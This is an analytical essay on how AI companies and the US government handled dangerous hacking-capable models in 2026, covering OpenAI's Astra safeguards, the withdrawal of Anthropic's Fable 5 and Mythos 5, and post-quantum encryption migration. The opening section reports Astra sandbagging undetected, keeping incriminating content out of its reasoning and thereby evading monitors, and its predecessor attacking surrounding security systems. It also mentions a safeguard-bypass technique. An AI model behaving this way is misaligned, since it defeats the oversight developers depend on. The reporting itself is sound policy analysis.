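OpenAI decided to release its Astra model only if criminals could not use it for serious attacks and OpenAI could detect and stop the model if it acted without permission. To prevent attacks, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. To catch unauthorised actions, it monitored Astra's reasoning and actions whenever customers used the model with tools. The monitor could stop legitimate work by mistake, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

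In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). OpenAI therefore also needed its other safeguards, such as programs that detect misuse and stricter limits for suspicious accounts.

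The results on unauthorised action look better. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks in which they could attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found these weaknesses mainly by instructing the model to evade monitoring. It disclosed them on the day of release, but they affect one of the safeguards the release depended on.

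Anthropic, which no longer had a promise to pause, is a rough comparison for OpenAI. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that it had paused some training. Incidents can evidently lead a company to pause without having promised to, so OpenAI's two-week pause is weak evidence for its framework. The additional monitoring of Astra is better evidence.

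Political pressure may also have contributed to OpenAI's decision to delay Astra. An official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company had voluntarily told the White House about the delay. By then, OpenAI knew that the government could act against a model it considered dangerous.

### Washington's order on early access

The US government had about two months' notice that AI models were becoming dangerously good at hacking before it cut off the Anthropic models in June. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had let the Commerce Department test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities alarmed officials. The administration drafted an executive order, abruptly postponed it in late May and issued a nearly identical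 one on 2 June, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". In the same period, they had to develop a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order explicitly did not authorise a mandatory licence.

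It also covered response capabilities, giving officials 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Officials also had to help small banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get better defensive tools. These instructions are useful because each has a responsible official and a deadline. But the framework was not due until 1 August, and the next difficult decision came on 12 June.

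### Two models withdrawn in an evening

At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreign nationals inside the United States, among them Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

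The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) suggests that officials had learned of a way to get around the model's safeguards by asking it to read a particular program and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that the technique revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Still, outsiders could test its claim that a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was equally capable, while the government made no testable claim in public.

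Anthropic says that before Fable's launch, it, the American and British governments and private testers spent a total of thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. This testing did not settle which kind of failure would justify withdrawing a released model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because the government had no agreed threshold and apparently acted on a report from Amazon.

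The government probably adapted an existing power. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often done this to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but it had never used the power against every foreigner.

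This gave the government a quick way to shut a model down, but partly by accident. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept the models running for Americans, including any criminals. The method would also not work on a model that people had already downloaded. Officials in RAND's exercises had wanted to know what they could switch off in a crisis. In June, one letter was enough to switch off models on an American company's servers, although no court had tested the legal basis.

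The fast shutdown also took the models away from people defending computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. A Commerce spokesman said the department had worked for two weeks to protect both security and American leadership. That may be true, but outsiders cannot tell whether the shutdown reduced the danger without knowing what the danger was.

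### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

The handling of OpenAI's model was closer to the procedure in the June order than the treatment of Anthropic had been. Officials saw the model before its launch, trusted partners got it first, and wider access came within 30 days. The order may have given both sides a pattern to follow, although officials had not finished the framework. But OpenAI had also just watched the government force a competitor to withdraw two models. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the threat of such action made the system voluntary in name only.

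Conner's centre opposes the administration on many issues, but he accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He objects to doing so without published rules. The framework was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether developers could share them with other governments.

Secrecy also reduces readiness. The government has good reason to hide test questions that could help attackers, but a payments company also cannot find out whether it might qualify as a trusted partner. If it knew, it could train its engineers now to find flaws with a new model. Otherwise, it may spend the first week of early access deciding who should have an account.

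The published record suggests that Mythos alarmed officials, who wrote an order and then used older powers before the new procedure was ready. It contains no positive evidence that scenario exercises influenced the government. They may have done so in private, and because the framework is secret, the lack of any reference to an exercise is only weak evidence that exercises played no part.

### A discovery that affected encryption

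When a customer pays online, encryption stops others from reading the card number. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. RSA, a widely used method, depends on the difficulty of working out two large prime numbers from their product. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could efficiently solve both this problem and the one behind elliptic-curve encryption, another common method.

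Nobody had a quantum computer powerful enough to break widely used encryption, but cryptographers knew which methods one would break and that replacing them would take many years. The American standards institute NIST invited proposals for "post-quantum" methods in 2016, let researchers try to break them, and published its first three standards in 2024. By December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) already had a deadline of 1 January for its own programme, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

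Then AI models became good at finding weaknesses in cryptography. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and improved attacks on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world was already choosing new cryptographic methods and AI could test them before they were adopted.

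The more serious discovery became public on 2 December, when the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately, partly because AI companies had reported weaknesses in current encryption methods. Eight large technology companies supported faster migration the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI explained in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, reported them to the government and withheld the details.

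Officials had to make people hurry without causing panic. British officials confirmed the discovery but saw "no immediate threat", while Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, called it urgent and advised people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). These reactions are compatible because replacing encryption takes so long that an organisation may have to start well before an attack is possible. Prince's advice is a sensible precaution, though the companies have not named the affected methods.

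### Why the replacement already existed

Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027, instead of "several years out", with critical systems done sooner. This is possible because the new standards rely on different mathematics, which the discovery doesn't affect. It had taken NIST about eight years to design a replacement and give cryptographers time to attack it, and no emergency programme could have done that safely in seven months.

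NIST's work on replacement cryptography is the clearest case in 2026 of earlier preparation making a response possible, but there is little sign that scenario planning produced it. Shor had proved that a large enough quantum computer would break certain cryptographic methods. Experts disagreed about when someone would build one, but they did not have to compare four contrasting scenarios to see that replacements would be useful. NIST's work was closer to a contingency plan for one known danger, with an unusually long lead time.

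Like good scenario planning, though, the preparation also worked against a danger that was not the planners' main concern. The credit union that reduced its dependence on Enron had benefited in the same way. The preparation worked partly by luck, because the newly discovered weaknesses were in the old mathematics and AI might instead have broken the new mathematics. NIST had partly guarded against that by approving methods based on more than one kind of mathematical problem.

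Expecting one danger can also make people misread another. Hale's report on the NSA's advice, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), opened by announcing that quantum computing had arrived. The actual news was the AI companies' disclosures, which the report also mentions. Prince suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards.

The standards are ready, but most of the work remains. A payments company has to find every card terminal, database and supplier connection that uses the old encryption methods, then test the replacements without interrupting payments. Some terminals may be too old to update. Otto reports that the episode has made agility the real measure of readiness. Here, that would mean being able to replace one encryption method with another without rebuilding everything around it, which would be useful again if a post-quantum method proved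 weak.

Delay can also do harm before an attack is possible, because spies and criminals can copy encrypted records now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as a simple condition. An organisation is in trouble if

time the data must stay secret + time to migrate > time until attackers can break the encryption.

Suppose the company's records must stay secret for seven years, migration takes two years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in five. A record encrypted just before the migration ends in year two must stay secret until year nine, but attackers who copied it can read it from year five. To prevent this, the company should have started migrating four years ago. Finishing the migration in six months would shorten the exposure of the last records encrypted the old way from four years to two and a half, but it would not protect records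 that attackers had already copied.

### How much the plans explain

The time each response took depended heavily on who controlled the thing that had to change.

| Measure | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | 12 June | hours |
| Restore both models | 12 June | 1 July | 19 days |
| Approve GPT-5.6 for broad release | 26 June | 8 July | 12 days |
| Prepare Astra for release | 7 August | 3 September | 27 days |
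| Replace encryption at Anthropic and OpenAI | before 5 December | first half of 2027 (planned) | up to about seven months after the announcement |

Washington's faster response in June than in December is not evidence that it was better prepared in June. The measure available in June was crude but quick, because Anthropic's models ran on computers the company could control and could be removed in an evening. In December, Washington had a good replacement for existing encryption, but installing it takes a long time because encryption is built into the products of thousands of companies, which have to work with one another while they change it.

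A fairer comparison considers what would have happened without each plan. Organisations would have had nothing well tested to migrate to without the post-quantum standards. OpenAI would probably still have tightened security after the break-in without its Critical threshold, but it would have had less reason to monitor every use of Astra with tools. The Commerce Department could still have sent its letter to Anthropic without the June executive order. The order may have shaped the release of GPT-5.6, but fear of another letter is almost as good an explanation.

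OpenAI says that its teams work through potential scenarios. Its case would be easier to judge if it disclosed whether any exercise before August had involved a model that might be Critical, and which of that month's decisions the participants had already rehearsed. Evidence that they had practised the wrong response and corrected it in time would be more convincing than an exercise in which everything went well.

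No known disaster has fully tested any of these preparations. Nobody has shown that Astra's safeguards stopped a serious attack, that withdrawing Fable 5 prevented one, or that criminals have learned to exploit the weaknesses in encryption. The encryption migration, at least, will be possible to check, because by July 2027 Anthropic and OpenAI should be able to show which of their systems still use the old methods.
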